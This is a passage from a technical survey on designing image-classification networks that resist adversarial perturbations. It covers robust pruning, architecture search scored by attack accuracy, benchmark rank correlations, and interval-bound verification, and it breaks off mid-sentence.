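In Piras and colleagues' benchmark, HARP scored 45.50% on ResNet-18 and 42.02% on VGG16 under AutoAttack with 99% of the weights removed. The only other method above 40% on both networks, FlyingBird, also adjusts the share of weights each layer keeps. HARP's lead of about nine points over LAMP can't all come from measuring layers under attack, because HARP also learns which weights matter. HARP also started with a more robust ResNet-18, which scored 49.48% before pruning, compared with 43.50% to 46.92% for three competing methods. Zhao and Wressnegger themselves found that two earlier methods improved when LAMP or a similar rule set the share for each layer.

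Results differ for filter pruning, which matters more to a designer because it changes the size of the layers. TwinRep beat HARP in all six filter-pruning comparisons on CIFAR-10, by 2.7 to 6.5 points. TwinRep trains each weight as a product of two numbers, then removes the weakest filters across the whole network. Layers can therefore shrink by different amounts, but TwinRep has no separate step to optimise those amounts.

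The best pruning method can also depend on the perturbation budget. In Piras and colleagues' curves for unstructured pruning, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird near 8/255, and the older HYDRA at large ones.

### Choosing individual weights by their effect on the loss

The size of a weight is a crude guide to its importance. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) instead uses second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights to estimate how much the loss on attacked images would change if a weight were removed. For a single weight $w$ with second derivative $h$, the estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. A weight of 0.2 with $h = 10$ scores 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 with $h = 0.4$ scores 0.05, so this method would remove the larger weight first. The full method also accounts for interactions between weights. Lee and colleagues found that the first layer's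 weights were highly sensitive to attacks, which suggests pruning that layer lightly.

In the benchmark, the method scored only 29.26% on ResNet-18 and 25.90% on VGG16 with 99% of the weights removed. Removing the smallest weights from every layer equally did slightly better on both. Piras and colleagues fell about five points short when they tried to reproduce the published results, but adding those points would still leave the method below LAMP.

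*Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) reports a clearer advantage over keeping random connections. Its method selects connections so that the sparse network trains much like the full one. On handwritten digits, a network that kept 1% of its connections this way was more robust than one that kept a random 3%. However, random selection is an easy baseline to beat, and removing the smallest weights would be a harder one.

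A pruned network also inherits trained weights, which may explain part of its robustness. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) found that inherited weights were a better starting point for small networks than random ones when an algorithm decided what to prune, but not when the engineer fixed the smaller shape in advance. To learn whether the pruned shape itself is better, an engineer has to retrain it from random weights.

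### Compressing a large network stage by stage

Compressive search also starts from a large network, but shrinks the depth and width of whole stages. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Sapkota and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. The program receives the depth and width of every stage, the computation the network needs, and the network's sensitivity to attack. Sensitivity is measured much as Huang, Wang and colleagues did, by the change in output relative to the largest pixel change. The program then chooses what percentage of each stage's depth and width to keep, and whether to use a more robust type of block there. After adversarial training, the program receives a reward based on the smaller network's accuracy under attack relative to the original's, adjusted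 for how much smaller the network is and whether it meets the computation limit.

The sensitivity measure covers the whole network, so it can't by itself show which stage to shrink. The program has to learn that from the rewards, which are noisy because they come from only 256 images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, larger than most differences between architectures in the previous section. Averaging over many candidates reduces this noise, but each candidate needs its own adversarial training.

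Wang, Sapkota and colleagues report that their networks are more accurate under attack than RobustResNet and have fewer weights. RobustResNet follows the fixed rules for depth and width that Huang, Lu and colleagues derived, and is a harder baseline than a network with every stage shrunk equally. Against AutoAttack, the program shrank the first two stages much less and the last stage more than it did against weaker attacks, which is consistent with those rules. But choosing a different architecture for each attack has limited practical use, because a real attacker can choose the attack after the engineer has chosen the network.

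### Adding a module at a chosen layer

An engineer can also leave the layers as they are and insert a small module between two of them. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, built one called A3 that scales channels down by different amounts. It averages each channel over the image and uses the averages to predict a mask, which marks some of the channels. If $s_1$ is the total size of all the channels' outputs and $s_2$ the total for the marked ones, it computes

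$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)},$$

then multiplies the marked channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$. With $s_1 = 99$ and $s_2 = 31$, $f$ is about 0.75, so the marked channels shrink to a quarter of their size and the others to three quarters. During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the same channels, and extra loss terms push the network to classify better with the reduced version than with the amplified one.

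Gonçalves and colleagues chose where to put the module by trying each position. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD training. For ResNet-18, "block" means one of its four stages.

| Network and position | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no module | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| After block 1 | 52.12 | 47.02 |
| After block 2 | 51.19 | 46.06 |
| After block 3 | 51.07 | 44.75 |
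| After block 4 | 58.66 | 47.28 |
| After blocks 3 and 4 | 44.28 | 36.87 |
| WRN-34-10, no module | 51.58 | 48.18 |
| After block 1 | 47.83 | 42.55 |
| After block 2 | 55.70 | 51.69 |
| After block 3 | 58.33 | 51.62 |

Under PGD, the last position seems clearly best, and Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that modules placed earlier interfere with learning low-level features. The AutoAttack results on ResNet-18 give little support for this, since the last position leads the first by only 0.26 points. On WRN-34-10, the last two positions are practically tied and only the first does badly. A single position picked at random would average 46.3% on ResNet-18 and 48.6% on WRN-34-10, so trying every position gained one and three points respectively. ResNet-18 was far less robust with two modules than with none.

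Most of the module's benefit under AutoAttack seems to come from training the network with it. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off in the trained ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 47.28% to 46.72%, still 2.44 points above the network that never had one. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell much more, from 58.66% to 51.56%, which suggests that the active module mainly makes PGD less effective. An attack designed for the module would be a better test.

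Two earlier modules, CAS and CIFS, suppress channels that respond to attacks. When Gonçalves and colleagues added them to the PGD-trained ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by 0.9 and 2.2 points, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.6. Both modules also lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and MART, and in WRN-34-10 with all three training methods.

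## Letting a search algorithm optimise test results

A search algorithm can run the design loop by itself if it has a score to maximise. The most direct score is accuracy under attack. The algorithm trains a candidate network, attacks it on held-out images and uses the result to select the next design. With standard training, this method has found designs that resist weak attacks better. With adversarial training, it has gained little over a search that doesn't use attacks, and in one recent case the final network was less robust than the starting design.

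### What each evaluation costs

Training the candidate networks takes nearly all the computing time in a search. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* describes NAS-RobBench-201, a table of results for all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 designs after adversarial training. Each network trained for 50 passes through the data, with seven PGD steps per update. Training every design with three seeds on each of three data sets took about 107,000 GPU hours, or 1.8 hours per training run. At that rate, a search that trained 150 candidates once each would need about 11 GPU days.

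On CIFAR-10, training one of these networks takes $50 \times 50{,}000 \times 8 = 20$ million gradient computations, since each image needs seven for the attack and one for the update. Attacking 10,000 images with 20 steps of PGD takes another 200,000, so scoring a trained candidate by PGD instead of clean accuracy adds only about 1% to the computation. If the network still classified 45% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, that attack would need more than eight million gradient steps and over 20 million further queries. This is comparable to the computation needed for training.

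Search designers therefore try to reduce the computation needed for training. They let candidates share weights, train them briefly on part of the data, replace adversarial training with standard training, or predict the scores of most candidates from a measured sample. Some also reduce the computation needed for the attack. Two earlier evolutionary searches, R-NAS and RoCo-NAS, scored every candidate on images attacked in advance, which takes no gradient computations but doesn't target the candidate's own weaknesses. Any of these shortcuts can change which design ranks first.

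### RobNet and the shared network

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one large network that contained all their candidate architectures in *When NAS Meets Robustness*. Its repeated cell has 14 edges, and each edge can carry a separable convolution, a skip, both or neither. A separable convolution filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels, which takes few weights. The four choices per edge give about 270 million possible cells.

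For each batch of images, the training program switched off a random set of operations, attacked the images with seven steps of PGD against the remaining network, and updated that network's weights. The researchers then drew 1,000 random designs, with weights inherited from the large network. They adversarially fine-tuned each design for three passes through the data and measured its accuracy under PGD on validation images. Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy considerably, because the shared weights had been a compromise between many designs. The average robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 50.3%, but many designs scored far lower.

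To find out what the robust designs had in common, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the 300 most robust and 300 least robust designs, predicting each design's group from its operations. The classifier was correct on 98.7% of these designs, and nearly all its coefficients were positive, so adding almost any operation made a design more likely to be in the robust group. Robust accuracy also correlated strongly with density, the share of possible operations that a cell contains. The 98.7% overstates how predictable robustness is, since it comes from the designs used to fit the classifier and leaves out the 400 in the middle. Density also partly measures size, because every extra convolution adds weights.

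Comparing designs of similar size partly separates the two. The researchers sampled 100 designs in each of three size classes, defined by the number of convolutions. In the small and medium classes, designs were more robust when more of their convolutions lay on direct edges, which join one node to the next, and fewer on edges that skip nodes. This pattern was not clear among the largest designs.

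They then let every cell in the network differ, which gave far too many designs to sample well. To discard poor candidates before fine-tuning, they measured how an attack changes the relation between a cell's input and output. For input channel $a$ and output channel $b$, they multiplied the two values at each position and averaged the products. If the input is 1 and 2 at two positions and the output is 3 and 1, the average is $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$. If an attack leaves the input alone but raises the second output to 2, the average becomes 3.5, and this pair of channels contributes a squared difference of 1. Designs with larger differences in the deeper cells tended to have a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. This evidence comes from only 50 designs, and a small gap can also mean that a network performs poorly on clean images.

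The researchers picked several representative designs instead of the single best one, trained them adversarially, and compared them with hand-designed networks. RobNet-free is the design whose cells differ from one another.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 78.38 | 45.10 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 86.43 | 46.90 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 82.72 | 47.46 |
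| RobNet-small | 4.4 | 78.05 | 48.07 |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 | 78.57 | 49.24 |
| RobNet-large, widened and deepened | 33.4 | 85.69 | 50.26 |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 | 82.79 | 52.57 |

RobNet-free leads the best hand-designed network by 5.1 points. Without retuning the design, the researchers also trained it on photographs of house numbers, where it beat ResNet-18 by 9.5 points, and on CIFAR-100, where it led by only 1.9.

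RobNet-free's lead may not come from using the attack score to guide the search. In Mok and colleagues' comparison, RobNet-free stayed about five points ahead of ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, but PDARTS, which was found by searching for low clean loss, did equally well with fewer weights. Both designs use small cells with separable convolutions, and that choice of search space may account for most of the improvement.

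### Searching among networks with standard training

A table of results for a whole search space lets researchers run a search hundreds of times without training anything. Jung and colleagues did this with their results for NAS-Bench-201 networks after standard training. One of their algorithms, local search, tries every cell that differs from the current one in a single operation and moves to the best. Each cell has 24 such neighbours, because each of its six edges has four alternative operations. The algorithm could look up at most 300 designs per run. The figures below are averages over 100 runs on CIFAR-10, and all the attacks use a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

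| Score guiding local search | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Adaptive PGD (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |
| Best value in the space | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |

Scoring by FGSM raised accuracy under FGSM, PGD and adaptive PGD by 4.4 to 7.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did not improve, although Jung and colleagues conclude that scoring by FGSM improves robustness to all the attacks.

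The last row gives the best value for each test, probably from different designs. Local search came within 0.14 points of the best possible FGSM accuracy, but under adaptive PGD the same designs were 31 points below the best. A longer FGSM search could not have closed that gap, because there was almost no FGSM accuracy left to gain. The design with 54.02% may not be robust either, because this version of adaptive PGD uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network's class scores are very large.

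Jung and colleagues found that robustness ranged from about 21% to 40% among 408 cells of equal size, each with exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions. In most of the 20 most robust cells, the convolutions came one after the other, and none of the 20 had a convolution leading directly from the cell's input to its output. Part of the range may reflect differences in general ability, since two convolutions in parallel can represent less than two in sequence and may also classify clean images less well.

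### Searching among adversarially trained networks

NAS-RobBench-201 supports the same kind of experiment for networks trained against PGD. In the benchmark paper's experiment, each algorithm had 150 look-ups, and the results are again averages over 100 runs. Regularised evolution repeatedly mutates good designs and discards the oldest. The table gives the chosen designs' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

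| Search algorithm | Scored by clean accuracy (%) | Scored by PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| Regularised evolution | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Random search | 47.0 | 47.1 |

The design with the highest average robust accuracy in the whole space scores 48.2%. Selecting designs by PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy gained 0.1 to 0.3 points, while replacing random search with local search gained about one point. At the smaller budget of 3/255, local search did slightly better when it selected by clean accuracy (69.2%) than by PGD accuracy (68.9%). The searches and the final comparison appear to use the same test images. This favours selecting by PGD accuracy, because the search then also picks designs that happen to resist the attack on those particular images.

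The clean accuracy in this comparison belongs to adversarially trained networks, so using it saves only the attack. An engineer saves much more by ranking designs after standard training, which needs one gradient computation per image instead of eight. The benchmark's creators checked whether this works by combining their results with those of Jung and colleagues. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ designs is

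$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between design $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Solving for the root-mean-square difference gives about $n\sqrt{(1-\rho)/6}$ places, which the last column shows for $n = 6{,}466$. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 2,640 places. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Test used to rank designs | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training | Typical difference in rank |
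|---|---|---|
| FGSM, after adversarial training | 0.998 | 120 |
| Clean, after adversarial training | 0.985 | 320 |
| Clean, after standard training | 0.970 | 460 |
| FGSM, after standard training | 0.937 | 660 |
| PGD, after standard training | 0.382 | 2,080 |

PGD accuracy before adversarial training is a poor predictor of PGD accuracy afterwards, because at this budget it is close to zero for almost every design. Its correlation with the same networks' clean accuracy is only 0.322. FGSM accuracy varies more between designs and predicts the final ranking much better, but clean accuracy predicts it better still. In this search space, an engineer who can't train every candidate adversarially should therefore rank them by clean accuracy rather than by accuracy under a strong attack.

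### Do weak designs inflate the correlation?

The correlations are probably high largely because NAS-Bench-201 includes designs that do badly on every measure, such as cells with most of their edges removed or with no convolution. Even the most robust cell with four of its six edges removed has a clean accuracy of only 53.2% and an accuracy of 31.9% under PGD. The figures are 74.6% and 44.4% for the most robust cell with three edges removed, and 79.5% and 48.3% for the most robust with none removed, so any sensible test ranks these three cells in the same order.

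Clean accuracy may predict robust accuracy much less well among the best designs than over the whole search space. Suppose that robust accuracy is the sum of a part that clean accuracy predicts and an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the predictable part has a standard deviation of 6 points over the whole space, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is $6/\sqrt{6^2+1^2} \approx 0.99$. If its standard deviation is only 0.5 points among the best designs, the correlation there is $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2} \approx 0.45$. In the benchmark's plots, the clean and robust rankings likewise agree well for weak designs and less well for strong ones. Even a correlation of 0.985 allows a typical difference of 320 places between the two rankings, enough to move the best design out of the top 300.

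The disagreement about the top designs matters little in this space because those designs are nearly equal. The designs chosen by clean accuracy were only 0.4 points below the optimum. But every design here has the same number of cells and channels, so this benchmark cannot be used to test whether selecting by clean accuracy would also find the gains of several points that earlier sections described from moving depth and width between stages.

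In the benchmark, the networks' accuracy on images damaged in various ways, such as by blur and noise, correlated at more than 0.9 with PGD accuracy. For images with severely reduced contrast, the correlation was −0.57, so that test tended to rank designs in the opposite order. Almost all the networks did badly on those images, so the differences may mean little. An engineer who expects low-contrast images in use should still test for them separately.

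Other search methods did worse in this space. Three methods that score networks without training them found designs with 47.1% to 47.2% accuracy under PGD, about the same as random search. AdvRush and DARTS did far worse than random search, finding designs with 33.0% and 21.3% accuracy, although AdvRush did well in the space its designers chose.

### NERO-Net

In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) deliberately left adversarial training out of the search, arguing that it hides how much of a network's robustness comes from the architecture. Their method evolves whole networks for CIFAR-10 instead of one repeated cell. In each generation, it makes four mutated copies of the best network so far by adding, copying or removing layers, rewiring them or changing their settings. It then trains the copies and keeps the best network. The search started from NSGA-Net, a design that came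 from an earlier evolutionary search and had shown some resistance to weak attacks.

Each run evaluated 400 candidates over 100 generations. With 10 to 30 minutes of training per candidate, that is roughly 70 to 200 hours, and there were five runs. For scoring, the researchers set aside 3,500 of the training images and combined clean accuracy $C$ with the surviving share $A$, which counts only images that the network labels correctly before the attack:

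$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C+\beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4.$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which clean accuracy has 16 times the weight of the surviving share. The best candidate had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, which gives a score of 0.798. Near these values, raising clean accuracy by one point increases the score by the same amount as raising the surviving share by 2.3 points, so the score favours candidates that keep clean accuracy high.

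A search that optimises the surviving share alone can select a network that gives every image the same label, because such a network has a surviving share of 100% despite a clean accuracy of 10%. Valentim and colleagues saw candidates like this in early experiments, so they penalised any network that gave one label to more than 90% of the images. They also scored candidates by clean accuracy alone until the average clean accuracy reached 80%.

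They chose FGSM because a stronger attack would have reduced nearly every candidate's score to near zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. The correlation of 0.382 in the previous experiment supports that concern but does not show that FGSM is good enough to replace the stronger attack.

After the search, Valentim and colleagues retrained the original NSGA-Net and the best evolved design from scratch, with ten seeds each. For attacks, the table gives the surviving share at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

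| Training and test | NSGA-Net (%) | Evolved design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 95.55 | 93.47 |
| Standard, FGSM | 39.73 | 47.88 |
| Standard, PGD, 20 steps | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial, clean | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 64.93 | 60.09 |
| Adversarial, PGD, 20 steps | 50.75 | 44.69 |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack | 47.13 | 40.40 |

With standard training, the evolved design scores eight points higher under FGSM, the attack that guided the search, but PGD defeats both networks. With adversarial training, the evolved design is worse under all three attacks. Over all test images, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 33.96%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. The difference of 6.7 points in surviving share is about 20 times its standard error over the seeds, so random variation in training does not explain it.

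Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training recipe does not suit the evolved network. They trained it in the same way as NSGA-Net, though it has 26.7 million weights and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. The larger network may need more data and more training, or different settings. This is plausible, since changes to weight decay alone can lower scores by several points, but they have not yet tested a recipe designed for the larger network.

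Another possibility is that the search found a network on which FGSM works badly. That would explain an eight-point gain under FGSM with almost none under PGD, because the single step would be less effective while adversarial images still existed within the budget. One way to check would be to score candidates by PGD at a small budget, such as 1/255, which should leave some images correctly classified and so let the search compare candidates. Choosing by clean accuracy after standard training would have picked the right network here, as NSGA-Net leads by two points. That agrees with the benchmark's correlations, though it is only one pair of networks.

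The evolved design does have an advantage when the budget limits the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length of the perturbation. With adversarial training and a Euclidean budget of 0.5, its surviving share is 70.98%, compared with 60.79% for NSGA-Net, under the two gradient-based attacks that account for most of AutoAttack's effect. Measured over all images, the lead is about eight percentage points. Valentim and colleagues see this as resistance to more than one kind of attack, even though the search used only $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and argue that it makes up for the weaker $\ell_\infty$ results.

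The two tests also differ in the size of the perturbations, not only the kind. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, changes each by about 2.3/255, whereas changing every input by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7. The evolved design may simply be better against small perturbations and worse against large ones. Testing both networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 would help to separate the effect of size from the effect of kind.

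### Searching for several goals at once

With $F_\beta$, the engineer must decide in advance how much weight to give clean accuracy. With a multi-objective search, the engineer can decide afterwards. The search keeps every design that no other design dominates. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose three designs have clean and robust accuracies of 85% and 48%, 83% and 50%, and 82% and 49%. The second dominates the third, so the search discards the third and keeps the first two. A common algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks candidates by dominance, gives priority to those that differ most from their neighbours, and recombines and mutates the survivors.

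Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, used NSGA-II to lower clean error and error under attack. They wanted resistance to five attacks, but running all five on every candidate would have taken too long, so the program drew one at random for each candidate. To make the results comparable, it rescaled the error to

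$$f_2 = \frac{\text{error} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the error of 18 hand-designed networks under attack $i$. If those networks averaged 60% error with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate with 56% error would score −1.

The search evaluated 1,500 designs. The program trained each one for 15 passes over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a single-step attack from a random starting point, and tested it on another 2,000. For comparison, Liu and Jin ran a search that considered only clean accuracy. They then trained all the chosen designs for 30 passes over the full training set. The four designs from the multi-objective search are listed from most to least robust, based on their scores during the search.

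| Design | Clean (%) | PGD, 7 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective 1 | 83.86 | 37.72 |
| Multi-objective 2 | 83.29 | 36.21 |
| Multi-objective 3 | 84.10 | 39.71 |
| Multi-objective 4 | 84.24 | 38.28 |
| Clean accuracy only | 83.58 | 36.97 |

Under PGD, the four designs from the multi-objective search beat the design from the clean-only search by one point on average. The best leads by 2.7 points, but that compares the best of four designs, as measured on the test images, with the only design from the clean-only search. On CIFAR-100, all four beat the clean-only design, by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

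The robustness score did not predict the final ranking. The two designs that scored as most robust during the search had the lowest PGD accuracy of the four, and design 3 dominates both. On CIFAR-100, the design that had scored as least robust had the highest clean and PGD accuracy. Brief training and sampling error are likely causes, since 2,000 images give a standard error of about 1.1 points when accuracy is near 40%.

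The basic iterative method (BIM) attack may not have worked, either. BIM is PGD without the random start, and Liu and Jin ran both with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Yet the four designs scored between 73.6% and 74.8% under BIM, about 35 percentage points higher than under PGD and far higher than under single-step FGSM. An iterative attack should not be so much weaker than a single-step one. Rescaling the error hides such a fault, because the rescaled scores from a failing attack still have the usual mean and spread. An engineer who combines several attacks in one score should first check that their raw accuracies are plausible.

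Liu and Jin later trained their best design for 200 passes with another single-step method and measured 58.41% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD. That is higher than RobNet-free's 52.57% under 100 steps, but the two networks were trained differently, and Liu and Jin did not use AutoAttack. Pan and Yao's results for the single-step method SSAT show that accuracy measured with PGD can fall by 13 points under AutoAttack.

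Later multi-objective searches add goals or reduce computation. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAM-NAS, which also minimises model size, and MORAS-SH, which combines measurements at two levels of accuracy. MORAS-SH uses a network with shared weights to roughly estimate errors on clean and adversarial inputs, and adds the output of a predictive model as a third goal. Fewer candidates then need a full robustness test.

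### Predicting the test result

A predictor can replace nearly all the attacks in a search. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) trained one large network that contains more than $10^{19}$ smaller ones, which differ in depth, block width and the number of channels inside each block. They attacked 2,000 of these with 20 steps of PGD and trained a small network to predict clean and robust accuracy from a list of the design choices. The predictor's typical error for robust accuracy was 0.7 percentage points on 300 other designs. They then ran NSGA-II for 100 generations using only the predictions, with a limit on computation.

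The shared weights have to be good enough to use directly, because the chosen network gets no further training. Mousavi and colleagues first trained the largest network adversarially, then used its outputs as targets for the smaller ones. When they picked the smaller networks at random from the whole range, the most accurate one was about 13 points below a separately trained ResNet-50 on clean images. RobNet's shared network also relied on random sampling, which is consistent with the large improvement Guo and colleagues saw from fine-tuning. Mousavi and colleagues therefore widened the range in steps, varying only width at first, then depth as well, and finally the internal channels. This raised the clean accuracy of the most accurate small network by 13 points and the robust accuracy of the most robust one by 14.

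The table compares the chosen network with a ResNet-50 trained in two other ways. RSLAD also trains a network to match the outputs of a larger robust one.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 PGD, 20 steps (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, TRADES | 84.7 | 52.6 | 54.6 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50, RSLAD | 86.0 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 26.5 |
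| ProARD's choice | 87.0 | 54.2 | 60.1 | 25.9 |

The chosen network is 1.6 points more robust on CIFAR-10 but no more robust on CIFAR-100, where it improves clean accuracy instead. These results don't isolate the effect of the search, because the training differs too. Training a ResNet-50 of the standard shape inside the same large network would give a fairer baseline. Mousavi and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD, so the robustness figures for all three networks may be too high.

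The reported 60-fold saving in computation applies to 50 devices that each need a different network. An engineer who needs one network would save little. The predictor also introduces a bias, because a search over thousands of predictions tends to pick designs whose robustness the predictor overestimates. An error of 0.7 points is as large as many of the gains reported in this field. Attacking the final few dozen candidates directly would correct most of this bias with very little computation.

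The short search times and high accuracies reported in the literature are hard to compare. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) lists search times of about half a GPU day for RACL, 4.3 for RNAS, which trains a DARTS-style search on perturbed images, and about 4 for WsrNAS, which estimates robustness at several perturbation budgets. It also lists an accuracy of 55.32% for RACL on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. When Mok and colleagues retrained a RACL design alongside its competitors, it scored 50.62% under only 20 steps. The score was nearly five points lower despite the weaker attack, a difference larger than the gain that most of these searches report.

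## Using verification results to choose a design

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A verifier is a program that analyses all perturbations within the budget together, so it can prove that no attack within that budget will work. Designers who need such proofs compare networks by certified accuracy. However, a low certified accuracy can mean either that a network is fragile or that the verifier could not analyse it in time, and these problems require different changes.

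### What a verifier returns

For each image, the verifier searches for the smallest lead the correct class score can have over any other score under perturbations within the budget. If it proves that the lead stays positive, the image is verified as robust. If it finds a perturbation that makes the lead negative, it returns that perturbation as a counterexample. If it runs out of time or memory first, the image stays undecided.

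Suppose that, of 1,000 test images, a verifier proves 600 robust, finds that 250 are misclassified or have a counterexample, and leaves 150 undecided. Certified accuracy is 60%, but the true robust accuracy could be between 60% and 75%. If a second design has 65% proved and 5% undecided, its true robust accuracy is between 65% and 70%, so the results don't show which design is more robust.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be below certified accuracy. A lower figure on the same images therefore indicates a mistake, such as using different perturbation budgets for the two measurements.

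### Interval bounds on a small network

Most verifiers start by bounding the output of every unit. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, one layer at a time.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an attacker can set each to any value in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The hidden units compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the output is the sum of their ReLUs. Each hidden unit lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$ before the ReLU, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 0.2, and the computed upper bound on the output is 0.4.

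The true maximum is 0.2. The first unit reaches 0.2 only when $x_2 = 0.1$, and the second only when $x_2 = -0.1$, so they can't both reach it at once. Interval bounds miss this because they record the range of each unit but not how the units depend on the same inputs.

Suppose the label stays correct as long as the output is below 0.3. The interval bound of 0.4 leaves the image undecided. Both ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative within the budget, so the verifier cannot replace either with a straight line. It can split the problem into cases instead:

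- If both ReLUs are active, the output is $2x_1$, which is at most 0.2.
- If only one is active, the output is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, again at most 0.2.
- If neither is active, the output is 0.

This proves that the image is robust. If the limit were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the input $(0.1, 0.1)$ would be a counterexample. Splitting always gives an answer eventually, but the number of cases can double with each unstable ReLU.

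If we now add 1 to each hidden unit, both units lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$, so their ReLUs are stable and the verifier has no cases to split. The output is exactly $2x_1 + 2$, which ranges from 1.8 to 2.2, but plain interval bounds still give 1.6 to 2.4. Loose intervals and unstable ReLUs are therefore separate problems, although loose intervals can make a verifier treat a stable ReLU as unstable.

For each undecided image, an engineer can count the unstable ReLUs in each layer and record how fast the intervals widen. If many ReLUs are unstable, the engineer can try training for stability or removing some of them. If the intervals widen quickly, it may help to use fewer layers, or layers that limit how far a perturbation can grow. If neither is the problem, the network may have too many non-zero weights for the verifier to solve each case quickly.

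### Training for stable ReLUs

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for unstable ReLUs to adversarial training. For a unit whose input lies between $l$ and $u$, the penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

The product $ul$ is negative when the range includes both negative and positive numbers, and positive when it does not. For the range $[-3, 3]$ the penalty is almost 1, and for $[0.8, 1.2]$ it is −0.96.

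They also made three simpler changes, in the order shown below. The results are for handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The verifier had two minutes per image, except in the first row, where it had an hour and checked only 100 images.

| Training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Average solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 |
| With a penalty on the size of weights | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22.0 |
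| With near-zero weights removed | 98.99 | 89.13 | 11.7 |
| With rarely needed ReLUs removed | 98.94 | 91.58 | 6.4 |
| With the stability penalty | 98.68 | 94.33 | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement came from having fewer non-zero weights. Removing ReLUs was the only step that changed the activations. If a ReLU was active on fewer than 10% of training images, the researchers replaced it with zero, and if it was inactive on fewer than 10%, they let its input pass through unchanged.

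On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability penalty raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The true robust accuracy lies between 7.09% and 31.28% without the penalty, and between 20.27% and 26.78% with it. The penalty therefore made the network easier to verify but may have made it less robust. At 2/255, the penalty raised certified accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

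Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues gave every ReLU the same weight in the penalty. They did not test whether targeting the layer with the most unstable ReLUs would work better.

### Width and depth for tight interval bounds

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval range. In the small network above, tightness is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The bound is loose because $x_2$ reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs. Their contributions cancel when both ReLUs are active, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes.

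For a two-layer linear network with random weights and $d$ hidden units, tightness is about

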